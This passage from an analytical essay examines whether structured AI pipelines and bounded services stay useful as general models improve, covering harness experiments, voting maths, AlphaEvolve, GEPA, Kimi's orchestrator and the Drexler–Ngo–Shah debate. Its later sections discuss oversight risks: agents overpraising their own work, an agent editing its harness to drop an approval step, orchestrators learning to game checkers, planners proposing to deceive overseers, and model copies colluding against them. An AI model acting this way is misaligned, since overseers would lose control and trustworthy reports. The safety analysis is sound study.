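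Rajasekaran's workflow for Opus 4.5 used three agents. A planner expanded a short request into a full specification. A generator built the application one feature at a time, in "sprints". An evaluator clicked through the running application after each sprint and sent the work back if it fell below a set standard. When he asked for a tool for making retro video games, a single agent produced one whose characters did not respond to the controls. The three agents cost more than 20 times as much, but he could move a character and play in the version they produced.

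He first tried to simplify this harness by cutting many parts at once, but could not reproduce its performance or tell which parts mattered, so he then removed one part at a time. With the next model, Opus 4.6, the sprints proved unnecessary, and the generator worked coherently for over two hours without them. He kept the planner because without it the generator started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features.

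The evaluator's value came to depend on the task. Rajasekaran considered it unnecessary overhead on work that Opus 4.6 could do reliably, but it still found serious faults in harder work. In a $124 run to build a music production program, it reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. Rajasekaran had found that agents praise their own work even when it is obviously mediocre, and that making a separate evaluator sceptical is much easier than making a generator self-critical. The separate evaluator therefore remained useful after the sprints, which had only kept the work in manageable pieces, became unnecessary. However, his evidence is a few applications that he judged himself, and he gives no measured success rates for the separate parts.

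Other parts of a harness become *more* useful as models improve. One is compaction, in which a model summarises its earlier work so it can continue a long task. Anthropic tested it on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 rose to 68% and Opus 4.6 to 84% with the same setup. Letting Opus 4.6 write code to filter its own search results raised its score on the same benchmark from 45.3% to 61.6%. Both additions let the model decide what to keep, so a better model can make better use of them. In the formula above, $r$ rises with the model's ability.

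Rajasekaran concludes that as models improve, the range of useful harnesses moves to harder tasks rather than shrinking. Anthropic has responded by making harnesses easier to replace. Its hosted service for agents separates the record of events, the program that calls the model, and the environment where code runs. This modular design is meant to keep the interfaces between components stable while engineers change the components or replace obsolete ones.

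### How much a harness can still matter

The strongest recent models also depend heavily on their harnesses. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, gives a model unfamiliar games without instructions and compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributed some of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results to this harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of moves and brief notes, and deleted the oldest messages when the history grew too long. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and to summarise long histories. When it enabled both features, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about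 a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways in September. Its Provider Adapter harness retains the model's reasoning between requests and uses OpenAI's own compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that it does not publish:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
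| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best result on the adapter also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best result on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher on the adapter with reasoning switched off than on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

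TNW also warns against a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which Sol used, Astra raised the best score by about 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. Changing the harness added another 37 points.

The adapter doesn't contradict Sutton, because it contains no advice about how to play the games. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, makes a similar distinction in his testing rules. The Decoder reports that he bars harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but permits general settings available to every customer. In January, Chollet and colleagues predicted that companies would absorb general harness improvements into their own services, as OpenAI has done with retained reasoning and compaction. They expected the best results on particular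 tasks to keep depending on specialised knowledge and on programs that verify answers.

The two harnesses also differ in what outsiders can inspect. On the Standard harness, Astra carries its plans forward in notes that people can read, although many are in a terse code of its own. The adapter carries forward reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. Relying on readable notes may therefore have lowered Astra's score on the Standard harness, but the 37-point gap probably overstates that effect, because OpenAI trained Astra to work with its retained reasoning.

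Several of the general systems in these cases also use a lot of structure, but more of it comes from the model. o3 checks one program against another and had 1,024 samples per problem. On one puzzle from the original ARC-AGI set, Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Pro used 96, so Deep Think had far more room to explore and check alternatives. When ARC Prize let Astra run code in a third harness, Astra built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program for navigation, others for combat and moving patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened.

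These cases therefore support the argument against decomposed designs in which people prescribed how to solve a task. They are much weaker evidence that proposing and checking will merge, or that developers will stop spending computation on many attempts. They also do not include workflows that people designed from the start to improve with more computation.

These workflows were built for higher scores or better products, not for safety, so their designers had no reason to keep a step that no longer helped. A limit on what a model may do can serve a purpose other than compensating for a weakness, so a stronger model does not automatically make it redundant. Developers might remove it anyway, since Anthropic advises them to prune "structure or boundaries" by asking what they can stop doing. But Anthropic's engineers strengthened one boundary because models were improving. Code written by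 Claude used to run in the same environment as access credentials, where an attacker might trick the model into revealing them. According to Anthropic, only restricting what each credential allowed would have relied on an assumption about what Claude could not do with it, so the engineers moved the credentials out of the code's reach.

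## Whether structured pipelines improve with more computation

Sutton asks whether a method keeps improving as computation grows, and a modular system can meet that standard. Most of the workflows that newer models made unnecessary had each compensated for a particular weakness in earlier models, so they helped little once that weakness was gone. Other pipelines use extra computation to get better results by repeating each step and comparing the answers, generating many candidates for a program to score, or revising their own instructions and division of labour.

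### Voting and the errors that samples share

Suppose a model gets a step wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and developers take the majority of $N$ answers, where $N$ is odd. If the errors are independent, the vote fails with probability

$$E_N = \sum_{j=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{j}\,\varepsilon^{j}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-j}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 5.5%, three samples cut the error to 0.87% and eleven cut it to 0.001%. But samples from one model are not independent, because a question that misleads one copy tends to mislead the others. In the simplest model that Anchan and Sen consider, all copies give the same answer on a random share $\rho$ of occasions and answer independently on the rest. The correlation between samples is then exactly $\rho$, and the vote fails with probability

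$$\rho\,\varepsilon + (1-\rho)\,E_N.$$

The second term shrinks as $N$ grows, but the first does not. With a correlation of 0.12, a figure Anchan and Sen use only for illustration, the formulas give these error rates:

| Samples | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.87% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.15% | 0.80% |
| 11 | 0.001% | 0.66% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0.66% |

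After about five samples, further votes achieve almost nothing. The floor of roughly 0.7% consists of the errors that all copies make together.

The correlation alone does not determine the floor, however. With enough votes, the majority is almost certain to be wrong on any question that the model gets wrong more than half the time, so the floor depends on how common such questions are. Anchan and Sen show that the same error rate and correlation are compatible with any floor from zero to 3.1%. In the worst case, the model errs slightly more than half the time on about 3% of questions and about 4% of the time on the others.

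The floor also determines whether a large amount of computation is better used for more votes or for letting one model think longer. Anchan and Sen prove that voting eventually has the lower error if its floor is below the error that remains however long a single model thinks. If longer thinking could not reduce the error below 2% in this example, voting would eventually do better with a floor of 0.7% and worse with one of 3.1%.

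Repetition helps far more when there is a reliable checker, because only one attempt has to be correct. If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, 100 independent attempts will include at least one correct answer 99.4% of the time, whereas a majority vote would almost always fail. But if the checker picks out the correct answer only 90% of the time when there is one, no number of attempts will raise the success rate above 90%.

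### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the most extreme demonstration of repetition. The paper's system, MAKER, solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. In earlier tests, leading models reliably solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as disks were added.

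MAKER gives each model call a single move to make. The call receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the resulting position. The system repeats the call until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other. If a call is right with probability $p$ and all the wrong calls agree with one another, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

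$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

Suppose that one call in a thousand is wrong, which is about the rate the researchers saw in short responses. The required lead then makes an enormous difference over the whole puzzle:

| Required lead, $k$ | Errors per step after voting | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in a thousand | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
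| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with $k=3$ and got every move right. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, because it cost much less than more advanced models and had a comparable error rate.

The required lead rises with the logarithm of the number of steps $s$, so the method's total cost grows as $s \ln s$, only slightly faster than the length of the task. By the paper's formulas, a puzzle a thousand times longer would need a lead of four instead of three for the same 95% chance of success, and would cost about 1,300 times as much.

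This depends on voting after every step. When voters compare longer stretches of work, whole stretches must match, which happens less often as they get longer. If each step were right 99% of the time, voting on stretches of 1,000 steps would take more than 10,000 times as much computation as voting on single steps. Dividing the task into small parts therefore keeps contexts short and also lets the system catch errors at each of a million steps with little computation.

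The calculation also assumes independent errors, and the researchers had to take steps to make errors more independent. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and badly formatted responses often came from the same kind of confusion. These responses were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they helped make the first two votes both wrong on far more steps than expected by chance. MAKER reduced these shared errors by discarding overlong or badly formatted responses instead of trying to repair them. Even so, one step took 18 rounds of voting.

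Voting cannot restore information that a handoff has lost, since every voter reads the same incomplete message. If each handoff has a tax of $h$, the chance of completing $L$ steps is at most

$$e^{-(L-1)h}.$$

Even a thousandth of the tax that Anchan and Sen measured on their ledgers would make success over a million steps practically impossible. A tax of one in a million would leave a 35% chance of success, and a tax of one in ten million would leave a 90% chance. MAKER avoids the problem by passing the complete state of the puzzle to the next step. The positions of the 20 disks fit in a short list, and nothing else about the earlier moves affects the next one.

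Few jobs have such a compact state, and the steps of a legal investigation or a scientific project rarely have one right answer that voters can match exactly. The researchers also put the strategy in every prompt, which is a clear case of engineered domain knowledge, and a short conventional program could have solved the puzzle. They acknowledge both points and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a known plan, separately from whether they can devise one. In their early attempt at the harder problem of devising a plan, some agents propose ways to split a task and others vote on the proposals. They call the results on multiplying large numbers promising.

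Even a known plan helps only if the model can perform each step. *LEAD* (2026) tested one-step decomposition on Checkers Jumping, another puzzle, with 32 votes per step from OpenAI's o4-mini. The model struggled mainly to work out the position after a move, not to choose the move. Performance with voting was close to the limit set by that operation, so dividing the puzzle further in the same way would not have helped.

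Meyerson and colleagues also claim safety advantages. They argue that a component given only one small step is easier to sandbox and audit, which is plausible for any task that divides this finely. They also argue that agents have more difficulty colluding when several run independently on each step. This argument is weaker when the agents are copies of one model, because a harmful tendency in the model could appear in every vote, just as a shared error does.

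### Search guided by an automatic score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses an evaluator instead of a vote. The user describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and a second program that scores solutions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop that follows:

1. The system draws earlier programs from a database, together with prompts.
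2. Language models propose changes to the code.
3. The system compiles the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
4. The best correct programs enter the database and become material for later rounds.

The system keeps a varied collection, for example by evolving several populations separately, to avoid settling on one approach too early. The models' weights do not change, so any improvement comes from computation at the time of use.

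In mathematics, users often have AlphaEvolve write search procedures instead of solutions. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the evaluator runs each procedure for a fixed time and scores the best object it finds. Each call to a language model can therefore trigger much more ordinary computation. This combines the two methods Sutton recommends, learning and search, because a learned model writes the programs that do the searching.

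*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists data-centre scheduling, simpler circuits for AI chips, more efficient training of language models, and matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's reported applications. Formal proof allows a similar approach because a program can check every step. DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score, although they took far longer than human contestants are allowed.

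The method also works outside DeepMind. An open-source successor, *CodeEvolve* (2025), equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, though the two systems' budgets were not matched. Its developers also compared it with the open-source systems OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve using matched budgets, and CodeEvolve came out ahead on six of nine problems.

All these systems need a score that a computer can calculate, and writing one takes human effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the rewards before the system moved towards valid solutions. The experts used their knowledge to define what counts as a solution, and left the method of finding one to the search. Such knowledge is less vulnerable to the bitter lesson than advice about how to solve the problem, because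 what the user wants cannot be determined by more computation.

More computation can, however, expose flaws in the score used to choose among candidates. Suppose a candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. On average, half of the top-scoring candidate's lead over a typical candidate is then error, however many candidates the system tries. True quality still improves with more candidates, but it may not improve at all if a program can exploit a flaw in the evaluator. *CVEvolve* (2026) warns of a related problem in scientific data processing, where a search can fit the development data too closely unless developers test the result on held-out data.

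General models have begun to take over control of the search loop. AlphaEvolve's designers decided how to choose earlier programs and when to call the model. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an autonomous agent controls the search, and a separate verifier scores what it finds. This removes the hand-designed search policy, much as hand-built harnesses were removed elsewhere, but still separates proposing a solution from checking it. The system is also built to reset the agent's context periodically, which saves money and helps the agent find new ideas.

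### Tuning the instructions inside a pipeline

Developers can also apply search to the pipeline itself. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that rewrites the prompts of a pipeline's components but leaves the models' weights and the order of operations unchanged. The method runs the pipeline on a few tasks and records each component's input, reasoning and output, along with any feedback, such as a compiler's error message. A language model uses this record to identify what went wrong in one component and rewrite that component's prompt. If the new version does better on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool of candidates and tests it on more tasks.

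GEPA chooses the next version to improve from those that score highest on at least one task, excluding any that another version matches on every task and beats on at least one. A version with a low average can therefore still be chosen. On four tests, this method raised the average score from 48.8 to 61.3, while always improving the current best version raised it only to 54.9. With the simpler rule, the search tended to find one good strategy early and then waste its budget trying to refine it.

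Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that updates the model's weights using the final score. Both started from the same pipelines, built on the small model Qwen3 8B:

| Test | Untuned | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (delegation that protects privacy) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
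| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GRPO used 24,000 runs of the pipeline per test, and GEPA used 3,936 on average. GEPA could learn from fewer runs because a written record helps locate a failure, while a final score shows only that something failed. Readable interfaces are therefore useful for improving a pipeline as well as overseeing it, and a system that passes vectors between components would lose that advantage.

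The experiment does not show which method would win with far more computation. GRPO was ahead on AIME, and Agrawal and colleagues stopped it at a budget small by the standards of a large AI company. But prompts tuned on Qwen3 8B were also useful on at least one stronger model from another company, raising GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0 to 62.0.

In a preliminary test, GEPA searched for faster code for graphics processors. As the search budget grew, the share of 35 tasks on which GPT-4o produced code that ran faster than a standard library rose from almost zero to more than 20%. This is direct evidence that a structured system can improve with more computation, although the range of budgets was limited.

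### An orchestrator that learns to divide work

Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, learns how to divide a task. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train its *orchestrator*, a model that can create other agents, give them subtasks and combine their results. According to Kimi's launch announcement, the orchestrator can direct up to 100 subagents making up to 1,500 tool calls, with no predefined roles or workflow.

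The developers chose not to train the whole system end to end. As *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains, a correct final answer does not show that every subagent did well, and a wrong one does not show that they all failed. Training them all on the final result would therefore give confusing signals and could make training unstable. Moonshot froze the subagents, which were earlier versions of the model, and trained only the orchestrator, using the reward

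$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The last term measures task success. The first rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because otherwise it tended to do everything itself. That reward alone could encourage it to create many useless subagents, so the middle term rewards completed subtasks. The developers reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so that only task success counted by the end.

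They also limited *critical steps*, which measure how long the work takes when subagents run at the same time. The count for each stage is the orchestrator's steps plus those of its slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step to divide 100 steps of work equally among ten subagents, the stage counts as 11. If one subagent gets 55 steps and the other nine get five each, it counts as 56. The orchestrator must therefore learn to divide the work evenly.

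The report gives these results on two tests of web research:

| System | BrowseComp | WideSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 60.6% | 72.7% |
| Single agent that discards old context | 74.9% | not reported |
| Agent swarm | 78.4% | 79.0% |

On BrowseComp, most of the swarm's lead over the basic agent disappears when the single agent can clear its context, leaving a gap of 3.5 points. On WideSearch, the single agent could not clear its context, and any task that exceeded its context limit counted as a failure. The comparison also did not equalise total computation. When ten subagents work in parallel, only the slowest counts towards critical steps, so the swarm may have used many times as many tokens as the single agent.

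The swarm has a clearer advantage in speed, finishing wide searches up to 4.5 times as fast. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose as training continued, which is the behaviour Sutton looks for. However, people still designed the temporary rewards and chose tasks that favoured parallel work. Outsiders have little chance of checking these results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other industrial system that publicly disclosed training its orchestrator this way, and concluded that Moonshot had not released enough detail to reproduce the training.

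### Whether learned roles remain legible

GEPA preserves much of what a safety design needs. People choose the components and their order, and anyone can read the prompts. For example, one tuned prompt instructs a component to search for facts missing from the first set of documents, which is the job its designers gave it. However, GEPA evaluates every component by the final result and has no separate test of whether the component is still doing its own job. This creates some of the pressure that Ought expects to blur roles.

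A readable prompt can also have harmful effects that a reviewer would probably not predict. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal to search for harmful prompts, GEPA added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary instruction. With the altered prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model copied the answer placeholder instead of filling it in.

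Kimi's swarm offers weaker guarantees than an open agency, where a critic is useful because the planner cannot skip it. Kimi's orchestrator gives subagents names such as "Fact Checker", but it also decides whether to create a fact checker, what to show it and whether to accept its verdict. Moonshot's reward does not protect the checker's independence, so training will preserve a check only to the extent that it improves results. Freezing the subagents may help keep the messages readable, because the orchestrator has to write instructions that an unchanged model can follow, and the two cannot develop a private code together. However, Moonshot froze them to make training stable, and a later version could unfreeze them.

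Some systems leave even less of the structure fixed. *AgentDiscover* describes Meta-Harness, in which a coding agent reads every earlier version of a harness, along with its scores and records, and decides what to change. If an approval step slows the system down without raising its score, the agent could remove it. Developers can prevent this by enforcing the step in code that the agent cannot edit. But if they keep training the orchestrator on final results, it will also learn which proposals the checker accepts. This restores the reward for manipulation that Drexler wanted to remove from his adviser.

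## One general model in training, bounded components in use

Developers decide how to train a model, and they also decide what each running copy of it may see, remember and do. People who argue from the bitter lesson to a single all-purpose agent usually treat these as one decision. A company can train one general model with all the data and computation it has, then deploy it as hundreds of services, each with narrow inputs, a short task, a few tools and no memory shared with the others. Sutton's argument applies mostly to training. If developers can decide on deployment separately, they could keep these limits and still benefit from scale.

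### General capability without a general agent

In 2019, Drexler's main example of a service that combines broad knowledge with a bounded task was translation, and he had some evidence that the breadth did not require a larger network. Google had trained one network to translate 12 language pairs with no more parameters than a single-pair network, and its performance was reasonably close to that of the best single-pair systems.

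His wider argument about demand was that no particular service needs every ability, and that a customer who wants a new service needs only some way of getting it built. He thought that imagining one agent that can do everything hides the work of developing and coordinating abilities without removing it.

Drexler later wrote that general models can fill every role in an open agency because "division of labor does not imply division of competence". He suggested that developers could use human feedback to fit the models to their roles. He has since argued that large language models readily play the diverse roles an open agency needs.

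A reader of the open agency proposal sketched how this might work. Each copy of the model runs for a limited session, returns an output and then loses its working variables. Before every run, a separate check confirms that the input resembles the system's training data. The reader thought even a self-driving car could work this way, because the checks would add little delay.

### The replies of Ngo and Shah

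Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the 2019 proposal with Drexler several times, replied in *Comments on CAIS*. He found it plausible that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. His main objection was that services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

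Ngo gave writing his essay as an example of a task that doesn't divide into separate services. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it constantly and draw on a lot of background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. He allowed that advanced AI might well be modular inside, but he expected modules whose roles people specify, or even just understand, to perform much worse than modules whose roles emerge from training.

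One reply is that a single copy of the model could handle the whole essay, reading the sources, forming the impression and writing the text, with no access to anything else and no memory afterwards. This avoids the handoff but puts more ability inside one component, which brings back the first half of Ngo's dilemma.

Ngo also argued that many services would need the same mental abilities, so it would be more efficient to combine them in one system that picks up new tasks without retraining. General models have largely confirmed this. But his argument supports sharing *weights* (the numbers a model learns in training), and copies with the same weights can still run separately. This probably wouldn't have changed Ngo's mind, since he thought a system that learned new tasks so quickly would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense.

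Ngo's point about the overseer is harder to answer. An overseer has to combine the services for each new task, and to do that well it needs a broad understanding of the world and episodes long enough to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it has goals of its own, it can use the bounded services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into services too. If so, they disagree about how competitive that division would be. Kimi K2.5's orchestrator is an early example of an overseer that its developers chose not to divide. According to *Open Thread 208*, Ngo later repeated that he expects unified, non-modular systems.

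Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Drexler's report, made an argument closer to the bitter lesson. He claimed that, given enough computation, data and model size, an opaque, integrated system will outperform a transparent collection of services on any particular task. He limited this claim to performance on the task itself, and agreed that structured systems would generalise better to unfamiliar conditions.

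Two years later Shah added that harder tasks require more computation and data. In the notation used earlier for Sutton's claim, $C^*$ is larger for harder tasks. At any given time, structured systems would therefore handle the most complex work. Integrated systems would gradually take over that work, and people would find harder tasks for the structured ones. Shah expected this pattern to continue until slightly past human-level AI and made no prediction beyond that. The pattern fits what Rajasekaran found at Anthropic, where useful harnesses moved to harder tasks as models improved.

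Drexler answered that abilities such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek probably have few direct links because of the nature of the tasks, while Shah suspected that the apparent lack of links reflects the limits of human minds. A reader of the exchange proposed a test that nobody in the discussion ran. It would connect the inner layers of two networks that do different jobs, such as playing a video game and translating Greek, and train them together to see whether the connections grow strong.

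Whether the links between fields of knowledge are sparse or dense matters less for deployment than it did in 2019. A general model can hold chemistry and Greek in the same weights whether or not either helps with the other. A company loses little by using separate copies for chemistry and Greek if the links are sparse. If they are dense, it can give one copy both jobs where that helps, without giving it access to the company's bank account.

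### What sharing a model saves

Vendrov thought modular systems might win because the cost of training could be shared, and his example was a robotic arm. A company could train one network end to end, from camera images to the torque on each joint, or it could connect a generic vision network to a generic action network through a common description of objects.

Suppose the generic networks cost $G$ to train, adapting them to one product costs $a$, and a purpose-built network costs $E$ per product. With $N$ products sharing the generic networks, each product's share is

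$$\frac{G}{N} + a,$$

which is below $E$ when $N > G/(E-a)$. If $G$ is £20 million, $a$ is £200,000 and $E$ is £3 million (all invented figures), sharing becomes cheaper at the eighth product. With 50 products, each pays £600,000 instead of £3 million.

Vendrov restricted the argument to cases where training costs more than running the system. If the two generic networks together cost a fifth of a penny more per movement than the purpose-built one, the extra running cost cancels the £2.4 million saved per product after 1.2 billion movements.

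The saving comes from sharing, however, and would be the same if the 50 products shared one general model instead of two generic networks. It is therefore a reason to favour general training, but not any particular division into components. Vendrov noted that hardly anyone outside the largest companies trained language models from scratch. He wasn't sure whether a model that someone else had trained and a user had fine-tuned should count as process-based or outcome-based for safety purposes.

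Drexler had made a similar calculation for machines in use. If $N$ vehicles pool their driving data, they collect a given amount of experience in $1/N$ of the time, and each bears $1/N$ of the training cost. He thought vehicles that learned only from their own experience could not compete.

Running costs can still favour specialists. A developer can *distil* a general model by training a smaller one to imitate it on one kind of task. Suppose distillation costs £45,000 and saves 0.9 pence per call. The specialist pays for itself after five million calls, or five months at a million calls a month. If a better general model arrives after four months, and customers expect its quality, the developer must distil again before recovering the first £45,000. This is how the bitter lesson affects specialists that lag behind general models, unless they are already good enough for their jobs.

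A specialised model can quickly fall behind general ones, as o1-ioi, which OpenAI had trained further on programming, did when the company released its general model o3. Because o3 was from a newer generation, this doesn't show that specialised training failed to help. The best general model may be unnecessary for small, well-defined steps, such as the million moves in Meyerson and colleagues' puzzle. Specialised parts can also be built on shared weights, as in Kuaishou's recommender, which has several decoders.

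Many of these savings depend on a router, a component that decides which model handles each request. Let a call to the general model cost 1. If a specialist costs 0.10, a check on its answer costs 0.05, and the check sends 20% of requests on to the general model, the average cost is

$$0.10 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.35.$$

The saving disappears only when the check forwards 85% of requests. Checks on more open-ended work cost far more, especially when they lead to further rounds of repair. Rajasekaran's planner, generator and evaluator together cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, although much of that paid for a more complete application. Permission limits need very little computation because ordinary code enforces them.

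### ARIA's change of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, had to choose between specialist development and general models while the general models were improving. It committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models and mathematical proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA (2025) assigned the machine learning to one strand of the programme and intended to award a single £18 million grant for it.

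ARIA cancelled that strand before awarding the grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explains that he had come to expect that frontier models would by default have many of the capabilities he wanted. The last four or five frontier models had each exceeded his expectations. He also thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen none of the applicants.

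His successor, Ammann, confirms in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million went to tools for mathematical modelling and verification instead. She also reports that the programme turned to making society more resilient because early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. According to the programme's website, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also cancelled a planned round of applications in physical systems, which were meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA considers this assumption refuted and now concentrates on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects.

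ARIA therefore gave up specialised training but kept the separate checker. In the revised plan, AI agents search for a program or control system together with a *certificate*, a compact mathematical object that proves the program or system has some property. A small, trusted program checks the certificate. Finding a certificate may take enormous computation, but checking it takes far less, and the check doesn't depend on which model found it or whether that model can be trusted. Better general models make this arrangement more useful. ARIA adds that this checker will be hard for a model to game, because a proof, unlike a test, must cover every case.

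The decision is good evidence of what an informed funder expected, but ARIA never ran the specialist project, so nobody can compare its results with those of general models. The checker is also limited, because a proof covers only what someone has specified. Ammann acknowledges that trust then rests on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to inspect.

### Safety claims that need narrow training

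Several of Drexler's claims in 2019 assumed that a service would lack abilities its task didn't require. He argued that an efficient translation system would never plan a route, just as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. Off-task abilities use resources, so he expected training under a tight budget to exclude them. But a general model used as a translator can also plan a route. Developers accepted the extra training this requires because the same model has thousands of other uses.

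Drexler's proposal for monitoring services is weaker for the same reason. He suggested watching which other services a system calls. One that organises food production should not need to call a service for synthesising neurotoxins, so such a request could trigger a warning. He also expected that a system trained with access to a good external resource would not develop the same ability internally, so using the ability would leave a visible trace. But a general model may already know the chemistry, so it could use that knowledge without making a request that monitoring would detect.

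Developers can still limit the information available to a component built from a general model, but only in part. Drexler's rule was that information missing from a system's inputs, in both training and use, will also be missing from its outputs. With a general model, developers mainly control the inputs in use. They can withhold a customer's address from a component, or the planner's arguments from a critic, because neither was in the training data, but they can't withhold organic chemistry, which was. Distillation, which Drexler listed among the ways to bound a component's knowledge, may restore some of the lost limits, but developers would have to test what the smaller model had retained.

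Developers can limit a component's actions and memory without training it narrowly. If the code that enforces the limit is sound, a component can't take actions that require credentials it lacks, however capable it is. A copy that starts afresh can't draw on an earlier session unless someone stored a record of that session where the copy can read it.

Short tasks offer less protection than they seem to. Shah gave the example of a planner that thinks for an hour and an executor that carries out the next step of the plan. Both are bounded, and he first suggested that the pair would not develop aims such as acquiring power. He withdrew the suggestion when a critic pointed out that a planner asked to cure cancer might propose deceiving anyone who would stop the plan. The dangerous aims would then be in the plan, where a person or another component could find and reject them. This check works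 with general models too, as long as somebody competent reads the plan.

### Weaknesses that copies share

The reviewer of a plan may be another copy of the model that wrote it. Suppose 2% of plans contain a dangerous flaw and an unrelated critic misses one flaw in ten. Then 0.2% of plans are dangerous and get through. Now let the critic be a copy, and suppose half the flaws come from a blind spot it shares with the planner, while it catches nine in ten of the rest. The share that gets through is

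$$0.02 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1) = 1.1\%.$$

More copies can't bring this below 1%, for the same reason that voting among correlated samples can only reduce errors so far. Agreement also becomes weaker evidence, because copies with a common blind spot would agree on the same wrong answer. This weakens a proposal from the reader who sketched the bounded sessions, who wanted clusters of 10 to 20 AI systems to confirm one another's plans on the ground that rational agents should reach the same answer.

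Giving copies of a model different instructions and evidence helps to some extent. Rajasekaran's evaluator found faults the generator had missed, probably because it used the finished application and because he had made it sceptical. Sharing weights also makes repairs easier, since a developer can correct an error in every copy at once, but all the copies have the error until somebody notices it.

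Deliberate collusion is a more serious problem than shared mistakes. Drexler argued that components collude more easily when they are few, resemble one another, interact repeatedly and can see what the others do. Developers can change most of these conditions at deployment. They can run many critics and let any one of them block a plan, give each critic a single decision and no memory of earlier ones, and show each one different information. But they can't change the fact that copies of one model have learned the same things.

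This matters most in the worst case Drexler considered, where each superintelligent component infers that others like itself exist and cooperates with them against its overseers. He answered that such a component would also infer that systems *unlike* itself exist, including adversarial judges, and would see that deception was risky. His answer is much weaker if every judge is a copy of the component it judges, differing only in its instructions and circumstances. A critic from another developer would restore some of the difference, though models trained on similar data may still share errors.

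### Training on long tasks

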